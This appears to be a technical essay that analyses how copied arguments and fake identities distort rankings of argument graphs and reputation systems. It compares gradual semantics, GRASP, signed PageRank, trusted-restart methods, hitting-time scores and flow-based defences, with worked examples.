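Adding nodes to an open argument graph is as easy as adding them on ResearchGate. arXiv stopped the fake papers with a rule about who may open an account, and none of the other sites rejected them for their content at upload. In both settings, the links also come from interested parties, since a paper's writer chooses its references and a person who posts an argument usually says which claim it supports.

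A support edge is easier to check than a citation, because a reader can judge whether the argument is a reason for the claim. This check would have exposed most of the purchased references, which the citing papers never discussed, but it would not stop copying. In the fire graph, every reworded version of the petrol-can argument would pass, because each is a reason to believe that the fire began in the garage.

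The warning signs from citation data work poorly for argument graphs. Identical reference lists are suspicious in science because a genuine paper cites dozens of works. An argument often supports a single claim, so the three honest supporters of the kitchen claim also have identical link lists. A hundred copies that each link once to the same claim would give the claim's owner a c²-index of 1, the lowest value for anyone with a citation.

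The web is too large for people to read, and page owners can hide who they are. A graph of the arguments on one question is easier to check because it may have only a few hundred nodes, and in a debate between two AI systems the organiser knows which side wrote each one. In a public graph with open registration, contributors can hide who they are, so invented names would work as they did on ResearchGate.

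Duplication can distort a ranking even when the owners are known. Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Wzrost cytowań zaniepokoił uczoną. Prace naukowe z chińskich „fabryk”?* describes a 2017 paper on forecasting cancer rates that went from 70 citations in 2024 to more than 250 in 2025, which worried its co-author Andrea Riebler, a statistician. Nearly all the new papers applied the same method to one public health database and differed mainly in the disease. Riebler and two colleagues examined 713 articles built on the database and found varied software versions and differently drawn charts, which suggests many separate authors rather than one paper mill. Companies sell software that produces such papers within hours. Riebler does not say that the results are wrong, but a ranking that gives each author a separate vote would still count the same method hundreds of times.

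## How copies change scores built from attacks and supports

PageRank treats every link as an endorsement, so an objection would raise the score of the argument it attacks. A gradual semantics avoids this. It is a rule that gives each argument a numerical strength from the strengths of its attackers and, in some versions, its supporters.

In the fire example, someone objects to the petrol-can argument by saying that the can was empty and had stood in the garage for years. Someone else replies that a receipt shows that a customer filled it that morning. The reply attacks the objection, which attacks the petrol-can argument. An owner can copy the objection to weaken the petrol-can argument, or copy the reply to protect it.

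### Three rules for attacks

Three well-known rules use only attacks. In each, s(a) is the strength of argument a, the sums and the maximum run over the arguments b that attack a, and n is the number of attackers.

- h-categoriser: s(a) = 1 / (1 + Σ s(b))
- max-based rule: s(a) = 1 / (1 + max s(b))
- card-based rule: s(a) = 1 / (1 + n + Σ s(b)/n)

An argument without attackers has strength 1 under all three rules. The h-categoriser adds up the attackers' strengths, while the max-based rule uses only the strongest attacker. The card-based rule compares arguments first by their number of attackers and uses the attackers' average strength, which is never above 1, only to break ties.

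Besnard and Hunter proposed the h-categoriser in 2001 for graphs without loops. Amgoud, Ben-Naim and colleagues extended it to all graphs in *Acceptability Semantics for Weighted Argumentation Frameworks* and introduced the other two rules in the same general form. They proved that each equation has exactly one solution, which a program can find by repeated substitution, as with PageRank.

The general form of these rules replaces the 1 in the numerator with a basic strength between 0 and 1, which might come from users' votes or from trust in the source. *Inferring Attack Relations for Gradual Semantics* (Oren and Yun, 2022) gives an example in which the argument that some tomatoes are rotten because they are a week and a half old has basic strength 0.9. There are two objections, each with basic strength 0.7. One is that the tomatoes were in the fridge, and the other is that a friend ate one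 and it tasted fine. A reply to the second objection, with basic strength 0.6, is that the friend is bad at tasting rot. The argument about the tomatoes' age scores 0.421 under the h-categoriser, 0.529 under the max-based rule and 0.258 under the card-based rule.

If two more people repeat the friend's verdict and the same reply attacks all three versions, the h-categoriser gives 0.299 and the card-based rule gives 0.167. The max-based score stays at 0.529 because the fridge objection is still the strongest.

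### Copies of one objection

The table shows the strength of the petrol-can argument in several situations, calculated from the three formulas with every basic strength set to 1.

| Objections to the argument | h-categoriser | Max-based | Card-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One, unanswered | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| Ten copies, unanswered | 0.091 | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| One, with one reply | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.429 |
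| Ten copies, with one reply to all of them | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.088 |
| One, with ten copies of the reply | 0.917 | 0.667 | 0.480 |

An argument attacked by k unanswered copies has strength 1/(1 + k) under the h-categoriser, 0.5 for any k under the max-based rule, and 1/(k + 2) under the card-based rule.

The rows with replies show a worse problem. If the receipt refutes the objection, it refutes every copy, so ten refuted copies should do no more harm than one. Under the h-categoriser, however, a reply only halves an objection's strength, so k refuted copies give the petrol-can argument a score of 1/(1 + k/2). Two refuted copies lower the score to 0.5, as much as one unanswered objection does, and ten lower it to 0.167. Under the card-based rule, two refuted copies do more damage than one unanswered objection, giving a score of 0.3 instead of 0.333.

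The defender can copy too. If r replies each attack all k copies of the objection, every copy has strength 1/(1 + r), and the petrol-can argument scores 1/(1 + k/(1 + r)). With one objection and one reply, that score is 0.667. Against ten copies of the objection, the defender needs 19 replies to get the same score, and each further copy requires two more replies unless somebody merges the duplicates.

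Copies are also easy to miss when someone asks which argument caused a low score. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (Al Anaissy, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) measures the impact of an argument or set of arguments essentially by removing it and recomputing the score. Removing one of ten unanswered copies raises the h-categoriser's score from 0.091 to 0.1, while removing all ten raises it to 1. Under the max-based rule, removing one copy changes nothing. Each copy would therefore look nearly harmless if checked alone, so an auditor has to remove suspected copies as a group.

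### What the max-based rule costs

The max-based rule resists repetition because it ignores the number of attackers. It ignores the number even when the objections are independent, so ten separate reasons to doubt the petrol can would leave the argument at 0.5, the same score that one reason would give. Amgoud and colleagues prove that an argument never loses more than half its basic strength under this rule.

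The fire graph shows the same drawback. None of the three rules uses support edges, but the fire began in only one place, so a program could enter each argument for one claim as an attack on the other. The kitchen claim H then has one attacker and the garage claim R has three. The h-categoriser gives H 0.5 and R 0.25. Adding two copies of the petrol-can argument produces a tie at 0.25, and adding three puts R ahead, just as with PageRank. Under the max-based rule, both claims score 0.5 before and after the copying. The copies have no effect, but the kitchen claim also gets no advantage from having three independent pieces of evidence to the garage claim's one.

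The max-based rule is also vulnerable when a copy of an objection isn't linked to the reply that refutes the original. Suppose the petrol-can argument has strength 0.667 because the receipt refutes the objection to it. Someone reposts the objection in other words, and the program that builds the graph fails to link the receipt to the new version. The new version has no attackers, so it has strength 1 and lowers the petrol-can argument to 0.5, the strength it would have if nobody had replied to the original objection. The h-categoriser gives 0.4. The max-based rule therefore protects against copies only if every copy receives the attacks that the original received. Ensuring this requires recognising paraphrases, which no scoring formula can do.

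Dung's original framework has the same strength and weakness in a more extreme form. Its grounded semantics accepts every argument without attackers, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats this with the arguments that remain. The petrol-can argument stays fully accepted however many refuted copies attack it, but a single copy that the reply doesn't attack gets it rejected. Bonzon (2024), in *Interaction in Multiagent Systems*, recounts the objection that led researchers to numerical strengths, which is that in an online debate it can make sense to rank an argument with many successful attackers below an argument with only one.

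### Axioms on number and quality

Researchers compare such rules by axioms, which are properties a rule may or may not satisfy. In *Ranking-based Semantics for Argumentation Frameworks*, Amgoud and Ben-Naim proposed the first axioms on the number and quality of attackers. Four axioms in the later version by Amgoud and colleagues matter for copying, and each compares two arguments with the same basic strength.

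- Counting: if one argument has all the attackers of the other plus one more with strength above zero, it is strictly weaker.
- Cardinality Precedence: the argument with more attackers of strength above zero is weaker, however weak those attackers are.
- Quality Precedence: the argument with the strongest single attacker is weaker, however many attackers the other has.
- Compensation: in at least one case, several weak attackers do exactly as much damage as fewer attackers that include a stronger one.

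No ranking method can satisfy more than one of Cardinality Precedence, Quality Precedence and Compensation. The card-based rule satisfies the first, the max-based rule the second, and the h-categoriser the third. Amgoud and colleagues illustrate the choice with two debates. When people argue about the best YouTuber, the number of followers is what matters, so counting is reasonable. When a Fields medallist asserts a mathematical statement and three students deny it, most people would believe the medallist.

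Neither example involves copies, but the axioms apply to them too. A copy of an unanswered objection is another attacker with strength above zero, so any rule that satisfies Counting must lower the target's score when someone posts a copy, unless another step merges the copy or removes its strength. Copies of a refuted objection also lower the score if the rule also satisfies Resilience, an axiom under which an attack never reduces an argument's strength to zero, because each copy then keeps some strength. Max-based scores avoid this effect because they violate Counting.

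A designer can also choose a rule between the h-categoriser and the max-based rule. Bonzon describes a family of such rules, the α-burden-based semantics. The parameter α sets how far the quality of attackers takes priority over their number. Written as a strength, the formula is s(a) = 1 / (1 + (Σ s(b)^α)^(1/α)), where the sum is over the attackers b of a. At α = 1 this is the h-categoriser, and as α grows it approaches the max-based rule.

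*Parameterised Gradual Semantics Dealing with Varied Degrees of Compensation* (Doder, Amgoud and Vesic) uses the term "compensation degree" for how many weak attacks, and of what strength, it takes to match one strong attack. In the α family, an objection with one reply has strength 0.5, so it takes 2^α refuted copies to do the damage of one unanswered objection. This is 2 copies at α = 1, 32 at α = 5 and 1,024 at α = 10. Again, a high α also discounts independent objections. At α = 5, ten of them lower an argument's strength to 0.387, not far below the 0.5 that one produces.

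Comparisons on graphs without manipulation would hardly show this difference. Bonzon and co-workers ranked the arguments in 10,000 artificial debate graphs and 9,460 random graphs under many rules. On average, the h-categoriser and the α = 10 rule ordered only 2.2% of argument pairs differently, although the same effect can take 2 copies under one and 1,024 under the other.

Two more axioms in Bonzon's list deal with refuted objections. Attack vs Full Defence requires an argument whose every attacker has been refuted to rank above an argument with one unanswered objection. The h-categoriser violates this once two refuted copies attack the first argument. Addition of Defence Branch requires an argument that already has attackers to rise when someone adds an objection together with its refutation. Under a rule that satisfies this axiom, refuted copies would raise their target's rank, and the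 target's owner would gain by posting weak objections and answering them.

### GRASP and its two-step defence

A newer rule has this effect at its default settings. In *GRASP*, Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026) wanted a ranking in which an argument gains when its attackers are attacked. A language model only scores how strongly each argument attacks each of the others, and a fixed formula computes the ranking from those scores. Different judge models agreed more with this method than when they ranked the arguments directly.

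The scores form a matrix W, where W_ij, between 0 and 1, is the strength with which argument i attacks argument j. A second matrix D records defence. By default it is W multiplied by itself, so that D_kj adds up W_ki · W_ij over all arguments i in between. If k attacks i and i attacks j, then k defends j in two steps. The strength of j then settles where

s_j = (1 + β Σ D_kj s_k) / (1 + α Σ W_ij s_i)

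The attack weight α is 1 by default and the defence weight β is 0.6. In each round, a program replaces a strength with 10% of its old value plus 90% of the value from the formula. This mixing affects how the calculation converges but not the strengths it settles on. When β is 0 and α is 1, the formula becomes the h-categoriser with weighted attacks. Strengths can exceed 1 because defence adds to the numerator.

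If the petrol-can argument has one objection, the objection has one reply, and all attacks have full weight, then the reply has strength 1 and the objection has strength 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The petrol-can argument has strength (1 + 0.6)/(1 + 0.5) = 1.07.

Ten copies of the reply lower the objection's score to 1/11. They also add ten units of defence, so the petrol-can argument scores (1 + 6)/(1 + 1/11) = 6.4. With a hundred copies it scores about 60, and the score has no upper limit. Under the h-categoriser, the score can never exceed 1, however many replies someone adds.

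Ten copies of the objection, all refuted by the same reply, have a total strength of 5. But D counts paths, and ten paths now lead from the reply through a copy to the petrol-can argument, so the one reply counts as ten units of defence. The result is (1 + 6)/(1 + 5) = 1.17, which means that repeating a refuted objection slightly helps the argument it attacks.

These are again calculations from the formula, not results that Misra and colleagues report. The next table repeats them for a defence weight of 0.25, the default in the program listing at the end of their paper.

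| Objections to the argument | β = 0.6 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One, unanswered | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ten copies, unanswered | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| One, with one reply | 1.07 | 0.83 |
| Ten copies, with one reply to all of them | 1.17 | 0.58 |
| One, with ten copies of the reply | 6.4 | 3.2 |

With k refuted copies, the target's strength is (1 + βk)/(1 + k/2), so the copies raise it when β is above 0.5, lower it when β is below 0.5, and leave it at 1 when β is 0.5. Misra and colleagues tried a grid of settings and found that agreement between judge models was almost the same at β = 0.25 as at 0.6 (Kendall's τ of about 0.62 at both). They conclude that the gain in agreement does not depend on a narrow choice of settings. However, agreement between judges does not measure how a ranking responds to copies, and refuted copies lower the target at β = 0.25 but raise it at 0.6.

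At β = 0.6, an argument that has survived an objection also outranks one that nobody has attacked (1.07 against 1). An owner who writes one feeble objection to their own argument and ten versions of the reply can therefore get a score of 6.4 without an opponent. Some people would still accept ranking answered arguments above unattacked ones, because speakers often benefit from raising and answering objections in advance. Bonzon notes that this habit is a reason to doubt that unattacked arguments should always rank first.

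Misra and colleagues prove a limit on strengths, but it applies only when α and β are small compared with the total attack and defence any one argument receives. If an objection receives ten full-weight attacks, the limit applies only if neither α nor β exceeds 0.025. They describe this bound as a worst case and treat α and β as values to tune.

*Attacker and Defender Counting Approach for Abstract Argumentation* (Pu, Luo and colleagues, 2015) is a precedent for counting paths. Its counting semantics adds defenders, subtracts attackers, discounts both by distance, and divides each step by the largest number of attackers on any argument. The division keeps all scores between 0 and 1, but it lets copies in one place change scores elsewhere. Suppose the discount is 0.9 per step, and an argument with one unanswered objection scores 0.1. If someone posts ten copies of an objection to an unrelated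 argument, the divisor rises from 1 to 10 and the first argument's score rises to 0.91.

Bonzon also describes ranking rules that can count a defender once per path or only once, and finds neither choice better in general. The choice does matter for copies. If GRASP counted each defender once, the reply to ten copies would add only one unit of defence, and the petrol-can argument's score would drop to 1.6/6 = 0.27. Ten copies of the reply would still raise it to 6.4, because they are ten different nodes.

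### GRASP's tests and normalised variants

Misra and colleagues do not test duplication. Their artificial test graphs contain chains of attacks, several attackers on one target, parallel attacks that meet in a common reply, mixed patterns, and random graphs of 20 arguments. GRASP broke 0.3% of the ranking conditions they derived from their idea of a well-defended argument. They report 22.8% for the "H-Categorizer", but their version uses the total weight of incoming attacks without the attackers' own strengths. GRASP without defence is closest to the real h-categoriser, and it broke 7.1%.

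Their debate data would not show the problem either. They asked the models to write arguments from six different angles, such as economic, legal and moral, partly to keep arguments on the same motion from becoming near-paraphrases. That is sensible for studying structure, but a debater who wants to win has no reason to avoid near-paraphrases.

They also ran four normalised variants, which change the response to copies in different ways.

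One variant divides all attack weights by the largest one. In the fire example the largest weight is already 1, so every figure above stays the same. Two other variants also rescale the defence matrix. If that means dividing by its largest entry, one reply to ten copies no longer provides ten times the defence, and the petrol-can argument falls from 1.17 to 0.27, below the 0.5 it scores with one unanswered objection. Ten copies of the reply still produce a score of 6.4 if the attack weights stay at 1, because each has a defence entry of 1.

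The remaining kind uses L1 normalisation, which divides by a sum of weights. The paper does not specify which sum. If it is the largest total attack on any argument, ten copies of the reply lift the petrol-can argument only to 1.01, so the large gain disappears. But refutation then hardly counts. Ten refuted copies leave the argument at 0.56, while an argument elsewhere in the same graph with one unanswered objection has 0.91. This is consistent with published results on the debates that the models wrote, where this variant ranked arguments almost exactly by how much total attack they received, with a rank correlation between −0.998 and −1. A copy adds to that total whether or not anyone has answered it.

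Even the default version had a correlation of about −0.96 with total incoming attack. The judge models scored every pair of arguments, so the graphs were dense, and a copied reply would attack most of the other side, not just one objection. The sixfold gain in the fire example comes from a small graph with a few full-weight edges. In a dense graph, the main effect of copying would more likely be extra attack on every opposing argument.

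### Signed PageRank

PageRank can account for objections by giving some links negative weight. Takagi's *Research PageRank* applies this to 12 claims from debates about AI research, connected by 7 support links and 8 contradictions. Each round, a claim receives a fixed amount, plus 0.85 times the trust passed on by supporting claims, minus 0.85 times the trust passed on by contradicting claims. As in ordinary PageRank, a claim divides its influence among its outgoing links. The program then sets negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1.

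A claim with no incoming links keeps its starting score of 0.075. A claim whose only incoming link is from a critic with no incoming links and no other targets scores 0.075 − 0.85 × 0.075 = 0.0113, which matches Takagi's published score for the claim that human feedback aligns language models. The claim "Bigger is always better", with one supporter and three critics, scored zero.

For a claim with m supporters and n critics, none of which has incoming links or other targets, the score is 0.075 · (1 + 0.85(m − n)), with a minimum of zero. One unanswered critic therefore cancels one supporter. In the fire graph, H starts at 0.266 and R at 0.139. Two copies of a single objection to H tie it with R, and a third puts it below R. Copying supporters works as in ordinary PageRank, except that new nodes do not dilute existing scores, because the starting amount does not depend on the size of the graph.

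Takagi compared the ranking with five expectations, and one failed. The claim that chain-of-thought reasoning works scored 0.040 because it had both support and criticism. A critique claiming that such reasoning does not faithfully reflect what a model does scored 0.075 because nobody had criticised it. Takagi calls this the "unchallenged critic" bias and argues that an unanswered critique should look suspicious, not reliable. That goes too far as a general rule, since a critique may be unanswered because it is correct. But if someone posts ten new versions of a critique, all ten are unanswered, and each starts above a well-known claim that people have argued over for years. The three attack-only rules have the same bias, since they give every argument without attackers the full strength of 1.

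Copies are also hard to answer in signed PageRank. A reply that attacks ten copies sends each of them only a tenth of its influence, so each copy keeps about 92% of its score. If ten copies weakened this way attack a claim with no supporters, its score still falls to zero. The defender would need twelve replies, each attacking all ten copies, to bring the claim back to 0.075.

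## Defences based on trusted nodes and costly influence

Under uniform PageRank, every new node receives a share of the restarts, so an owner gains score by adding nodes. A defence has to withhold that share from nodes that anyone can create, which means treating some nodes differently from others.

### Why some nodes must count for more

In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof. A function is symmetric if renaming the nodes leaves the scores unchanged, as in uniform PageRank, and Sybil-proof if no node can improve its rank by creating extra identities. The obstacle is that an attacker can copy the whole graph, node for node and link for link. A symmetric function must then give every node the same score as its copy, so the attacker's copy of the top-ranked node ties for first place. However, some functions that score nodes relative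 to trusted nodes are Sybil-proof, as Prost (2026) also reports in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*.

Farach-Colton and colleagues prove a similar result for any ranking that ignores the trusted set, even an asymmetric one that favours nodes by their position in a file. Suppose the input consists of two identical halves with no links between them. The scores add up to 1, so one half holds at least 0.5, and that half may be a copy of the original graph built by a spammer. The spammer would then hold at least half of the total score without capturing any existing node. The links do not show which half came first. Creation dates would, but a ranking that prefers older nodes is using them as a trusted set.

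### What an attacker must pay

Since links alone cannot stop every attack, Farach-Colton and colleagues measure how much an attack costs. Their spammer creates new nodes for free, sets the outgoing links of every node they own, and can capture existing nodes at a price, except those in the trusted set. The prices of all the other existing nodes add up to 1. Let P be the set of captured nodes, S the set of new nodes, C(P) the total price of P, and f(S ∪ P) the total score of everything the spammer then owns. The ranking f is σ-spam resistant if

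C(P) / f(S ∪ P) ≥ σ

for every attack that earns any score. Spam resistance is therefore the least price per unit of score. It is zero if a spammer can earn score without capturing anything, as with the two identical halves.

The definition requires only that some set of prices satisfies the inequality for every attack. The ranking's operator must then enforce those prices, for instance by monitoring the most valuable nodes. High spam resistance therefore means that the operator can make spammers pay, but it does not guarantee that they always will.

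In its simplest form, personalised PageRank always restarts its random walk at one node, the centre. If the centre is a trusted node, the walk never restarts at a new node, so the new node scores zero unless a node with a non-zero score links to it. A spammer must therefore capture a node that the walk visits to gain any score.

Suppose a spammer captures a node with score x, meaning that the random walker spends a share x of its steps there. The spammer changes the node's links so that they lead only to the spammer's own nodes. Once the walker arrives, it cannot leave before the next restart, which takes 1/ε steps on average, where ε is the reset probability. The spammer's total score is therefore at most about x/ε, however many copies the spammer adds. For ε = 0.15, that is about 6.7 times the score of the captured node.

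Farach-Colton and colleagues prove that personalised PageRank with a trusted centre and reset probability ε is ε-spam resistant on every graph. This means that if each node's price is proportional to its score, a spammer who wants a given share of the total score must pay at least ε times that share of the combined price of all untrusted nodes. With ε = 0.15, a tenth of the total score costs at least 1.5% of that combined price. The guarantee can't be improved much, because in a large graph where every node links to every other, no prices can raise the resistance noticeably above ε/(1 − ε), or 0.176.

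The same bound holds when restarts are spread over several trusted nodes. If dead ends link to themselves, the resulting ranking is a weighted average of the rankings from restarting at each trusted node alone, and averaging the prices with the same weights preserves the inequality.

### TrustRank and EigenTrust

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen published TrustRank in 2004 to separate good web pages from spam. It first runs PageRank with all links reversed to find pages from which a walker can reach many others. People inspect the best candidates and keep the good ones. PageRank then runs on the original links, with the walker restarting only at the pages they kept. TrustRank assumes that good pages rarely link to spam, but a spammer can get around this without taking over a trusted page by posting a link on its message board.

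EigenTrust (2003) ranks the members of file-sharing networks. Each member rates every other member by the number of satisfactory downloads minus the number of unsatisfactory ones. EigenTrust replaces negative ratings with zero and divides each member's ratings by their sum, so nobody gains influence by giving enormous ratings. It then runs PageRank on the weighted links, restarting at members the network's designers trust. The method works only if these members are honest and the others mostly rate honestly.

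Both systems exclude new nodes from restarts, but neither is Sybil-proof in Cheng and Friedman's sense. A member who has earned some trust can still raise its score by forming a two-node loop with a second identity.

### Vetted evidence in the fire graph

Suppose an examiner has checked that the four original supporting arguments in the fire graph are genuine and has fixed their outgoing links, because a node can't be trusted if its owner can still change its links. When the walker restarts, it now chooses each of the four with probability 1/4. If each of them scores c, H scores 3 × 0.85c = 2.55c and R scores 0.85c. The scores total 7.4c and must sum to 1, so c is 0.135, H scores 0.345 and R scores 0.115.

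A copy of the petrol-can argument has no restarts and no incoming links, so it scores zero and passes nothing on to R. Adding any number of copies therefore leaves every score unchanged. The copies also do not dilute H, so this solves both the ranking problem and the problem of fixed cut-offs.

H now scores three times as much as R because it has three vetted supporters and R has one. In a graph this shallow, the defence amounts to counting vetted arguments. On the web, trust spreads from a vetted page to the pages it links to, and from there to others. In an argument graph, support edges run from reasons to claims, so trust reaches the claims but not new evidence. If someone posts camera footage of smoke in the kitchen after the vetting, it scores zero, just like a copy, until someone vets it or a trusted node links to it. For trust to reach new evidence, the graph needs another kind of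 edge, such as a link from a forensic laboratory to the reports it has checked.

Copies inside the trusted set still count in full. If H's three arguments all repeat one source and the examiner misses this, H keeps three times the score of R. Finding that mistake requires comparing the arguments' content or sources.

### Hitting time

Trusted restarts are also vulnerable to loops. R gets a legitimate score of 0.115 from the petrol-can argument, but its owner can add four copies of that argument and link R back to all five supporters. A walker that reaches R then keeps returning to it, which raises R's score to 0.251, above H's 0.209. Deleting circular support would prevent this, as would a score that ignores return visits.

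Hopcroft and Sheldon propose such a score. It is the probability p that a walker reaches a node between one restart and the next, which is their formula for PageRank without the factor for returning visits. They call it a reputation based on hitting time, because p determines the average time the walker takes to first reach the node.

The table gives both scores for the fire graph, with a jump from a dead end counted as a restart.

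| Score and restarts | No copies | Four copies | Four copies, and R links back |
|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank, uniform | H 0.378, R 0.197 | H 0.211, R 0.313 | H 0.076, R 0.406 |
| PageRank, vetted supporters only | H 0.345, R 0.115 | H 0.345, R 0.115 | H 0.209, R 0.251 |
| Hitting time, uniform | H 0.592, R 0.308 | H 0.355, R 0.525 | H 0.355, R 0.525 |
| Hitting time, vetted supporters only | H 0.638, R 0.213 | H 0.638, R 0.213 | H 0.638, R 0.213 |

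Hitting time stops the loop and vetted restarts stop the copies, so R's owner gains nothing only when the ranking uses both.

A node's outgoing links do not affect its own p. Hopcroft and Sheldon prove that a node can damage another by changing these links only to the extent that walkers reached the other node through it. Changing its links never lets a node overtake one with at least twice its reputation. At a reset probability of 0.15, it lets a node catch up with at most 13 nodes that had at least 1.5 times its reputation.

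Their bound for Sybils depends on ρ, the share of restarts that goes to the new nodes. By adding Sybils, an attacker with reputation p can raise it to at most (1 − ρ)p + ρ. Four copies among ten nodes receive 40% of uniform restarts, so the limit for R is 0.6 × 0.308 + 0.4 = 0.585; R reaches 0.525. If new nodes receive no restarts, ρ is zero and Sybils cannot raise the attacker's reputation.

The score takes longer to compute than PageRank, though not prohibitively long. Hopcroft and Sheldon's formula gives about 10,600 short random walks per node, plus one PageRank calculation, to estimate the return probability to within 10% with 99% confidence for each node. For a graph of a few hundred arguments, a program can also solve the equations exactly.

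Liu, Parkes and Seuken proposed a personalised version in 2016, in which every walk starts at the person who asks for the ranking. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) point out in *MeritRank* that an attacker can still arrange Sybils in a chain, where every node receives some reputation. At a reset probability of 0.15, each node scores 0.85 times as much as the one before, so the total score of an endless chain is 6.7 times that of its first node. The chain does not raise the first node's score, but its nodes can fill a list of results. In the fire graph, R's owner could add a claim that follows from R, then another that follows from that claim, and so on, and all of them would score above zero.

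### The price in accuracy

Restarting at a few trusted nodes raises their scores and those of nodes near them, even when nobody cheats. Farach-Colton and colleagues compare each node's score with the share of time that a random walker who never restarts would spend there. To ignore differences between tiny scores, they first raise any score below 1/n^δ to that value, where n is the number of nodes and δ is at least 1. The distortion at a node is the larger of the two resulting scores divided by the smaller. The distortion of a ranking is the highest distortion at any node, so a perfect ranking has distortion 1.

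Personalised PageRank does badly on this measure because the centre always scores at least the reset probability, ε. In a graph of 1,000 nodes that all link to one another, a plain random walk gives each node a score of 0.001, but with ε = 0.15 the centre scores at least 0.15, so the distortion is at least 150. With this ε, at most 13 choices of centre in any graph keep the distortion at or below 2. Uniform PageRank is exact on the 1,000-node graph but can be equally inaccurate on other graphs.

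Farach-Colton and colleagues try to keep the spam resistance and remove most of the distortion with a method they call Min-PPR:

1. Choose k trusted nodes as centres.
2. Compute a personalised PageRank from each centre.
3. Give each node the lowest of its k scores.
4. Divide all scores by their total so that they add up to 1.

A centre and its neighbours get too much score in their own ranking but about the right score in a ranking with a distant centre. Taking each node's minimum score across the rankings removes the excess, and the result is a PageRank with the same reset probability and some other reset vector. Taking the median may instead give a result that matches only a PageRank with a reset probability above one half, in which the choice of reset nodes outweighs the links.

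The guarantees require a graph that mixes fast, meaning that the walker's position soon hardly depends on where it started. Let T be the number of steps this takes. If a designer draws the k centres at random, with probabilities given by any PageRank, then with probability at least 1 − n/4^k the distortion is at most

1 + 210 · ε · δ · T · log₂ n

provided that the second term is no greater than 1. The spam resistance is at least ε/(3k) if T is at most 1/(3ε(3 + log₂ n)).

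These conditions are hard to meet. At a reset probability of 0.15, no graph with more than one node satisfies even the condition for spam resistance. For a graph of 1,000 nodes with T = 10 and δ = 1, the distortion bound requires a reset probability of about 1 in 21,000 or less. Nine centres would then suffice with probability 99.6%, but the guaranteed price per unit of score would be only about 1/570,000. A node of average price costs 1/1,000 to capture, so the guarantee would not rule out a spammer taking nearly the whole score by capturing one node. The constants may well be loose, and Min-PPR may do better in practice. Even so, longer walks between restarts improve accuracy but weaken spam resistance.

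Distortion is meaningful only if a plain walker settles into one long-run pattern. In the fire graph the walker gets stuck at H or R, and a walker also gets stuck in any argument graph without circular support. For such graphs, a designer needs another measure, such as agreement with human judges on a graph that nobody has manipulated.

Min-PPR also requires a node that all the centres can reach. H's supporters reach only H and the petrol-can argument reaches only R, so the algorithm would keep the largest group of centres that meets the condition and drop the petrol-can argument. H would then score 1 and everything else 0. In a debate between rival claims, each side's evidence will often lead only to that side's conclusion.

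### Flow limits and decay

Another approach limits how much endorsement each link can carry. A node's maximum-flow score is the most endorsement that can flow between it and a trusted starting node. Nasrulin and colleagues note that an attacker can get around this with parallel identities. The method computes each node's flow separately, so a hundred identities behind one link each score as much as a single identity would.

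SumUp, which Tran, Min, Li and Subramanian introduced in 2009 to collect votes on online content, computes one flow for all voters together. A trusted collector distributes tickets through a social network, and the tickets determine how many votes each link can carry. Links near the collector can carry more, and most distant links can carry one. A thousand identities behind a single link with capacity one can therefore deliver only one vote between them. With high probability, the number of fake votes collected is no larger than the number of links from honest people to the attacker.

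This protection holds only if such links are hard to get. Prost cites work by Schoenebeck and co-workers showing that attacks at the edge of a network defeat some methods that rely on this assumption. SumUp also needs a network of people or accounts. The support edges of an argument graph do not qualify, because whoever posts a copy can link it to R without anyone's consent. If five accounts post the petrol-can argument and its copies, and all five connect to the rest of the network through one contact, SumUp would count them as one vote.

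MeritRank starts from scores such as personalised PageRank and applies reductions that lower Sybils' scores most. Nasrulin and colleagues call a score Sybil tolerant if the reputation an attacker gains from fake identities, divided by what the attacker earned honestly, stays below a constant as the number of identities grows. They study three reductions. Transitivity decay ends each random walk with a fixed probability at each step, which limits long chains. Connectivity decay multiplies a node's score by 1 − β if too large a share of the walks that reach it pass through one other node. Epoch decay gives old feedback less weight.

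The simulated attacks used three years of activity by 2,057 users in the forum of MakerDAO, an organisation whose members vote on how to run it. The walks started at an artificial node linked to the ten users with the highest reputation. The attacker was one of those ten, which makes this a hard test because the attacker begins with trust directly from the source. Transitivity decay kept the attacker's gain bounded. Connectivity decay reduced it further and changed the other scores less. Epoch decay increased the gain, because it gives more weight to recent feedback and the attacker could create new identities every week.

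Nasrulin and colleagues measured the downside of decay as the average percentage change from the scores without decay. This shows how much decay alters the ranking but not whether it makes the ranking worse.

In the fire graph, every walk that reaches R passes through the petrol-can argument, while each of H's supporters accounts for a third of the walks to H. Connectivity decay with β = 0.5 would halve R's score and, if the threshold is above one third, leave H's unchanged. The decay favours claims with several lines of support, but it would also halve the score of a claim that rests on one conclusive proof.

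### A starting score for every identity

Some designers give every node a small starting score, because otherwise the ranking would not discover good new nodes. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose AgentRank-UC for ranking AI agents that call on one another for tasks. It runs two PageRanks. The first produces a usage score from how often agents call each other, and the second produces a competence score by weighting those calls by their success, quality, speed, cost and safety. Each PageRank has its own reset vector, called a prior, with a positive entry for every agent, so every agent starts with some score in both. An agent's final score is proportional to x^p · y^(1−p), where x is its usage score, y is its competence score and p sets the balance between them.

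Krishanamachari and Rajesh include what they call an illustrative result on Sybil non-amplification, and the equations for x and y do imply a limit. As with the closed farm, a group of fake agents that nobody else calls gets a share of each score equal to its share of the restarts, which here is its share of the prior. The fakes can report a million successful calls to one another without raising that share. With a uniform prior, however, a thousand fakes alongside a thousand real agents get half of each score.

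Combining the two scores can loosen this limit, because the fakes' share of the final score can exceed their share of either one. Suppose the fakes hold 10% of usage and 10% of competence, both distributed among them in the same way. One real agent has 80% of usage and 10% of competence, and another has 10% of usage and 80% of competence. With p = 0.5, the formula lowers both real agents' scores because of this imbalance, and the fakes end up with 15% of the final score.

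Protection has to come from the prior and from the cost of obtaining an identity. Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest giving a higher prior to agents that are verified or have put up a deposit, and letting the influence of new agents grow slowly. Callers sign their reports, and an auditor checks 1 to 5% of the reported relationships in each period. These measures make it more expensive to keep adding new identities, but how much more depends on how strictly the operator verifies them.

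### The lowest of several scores

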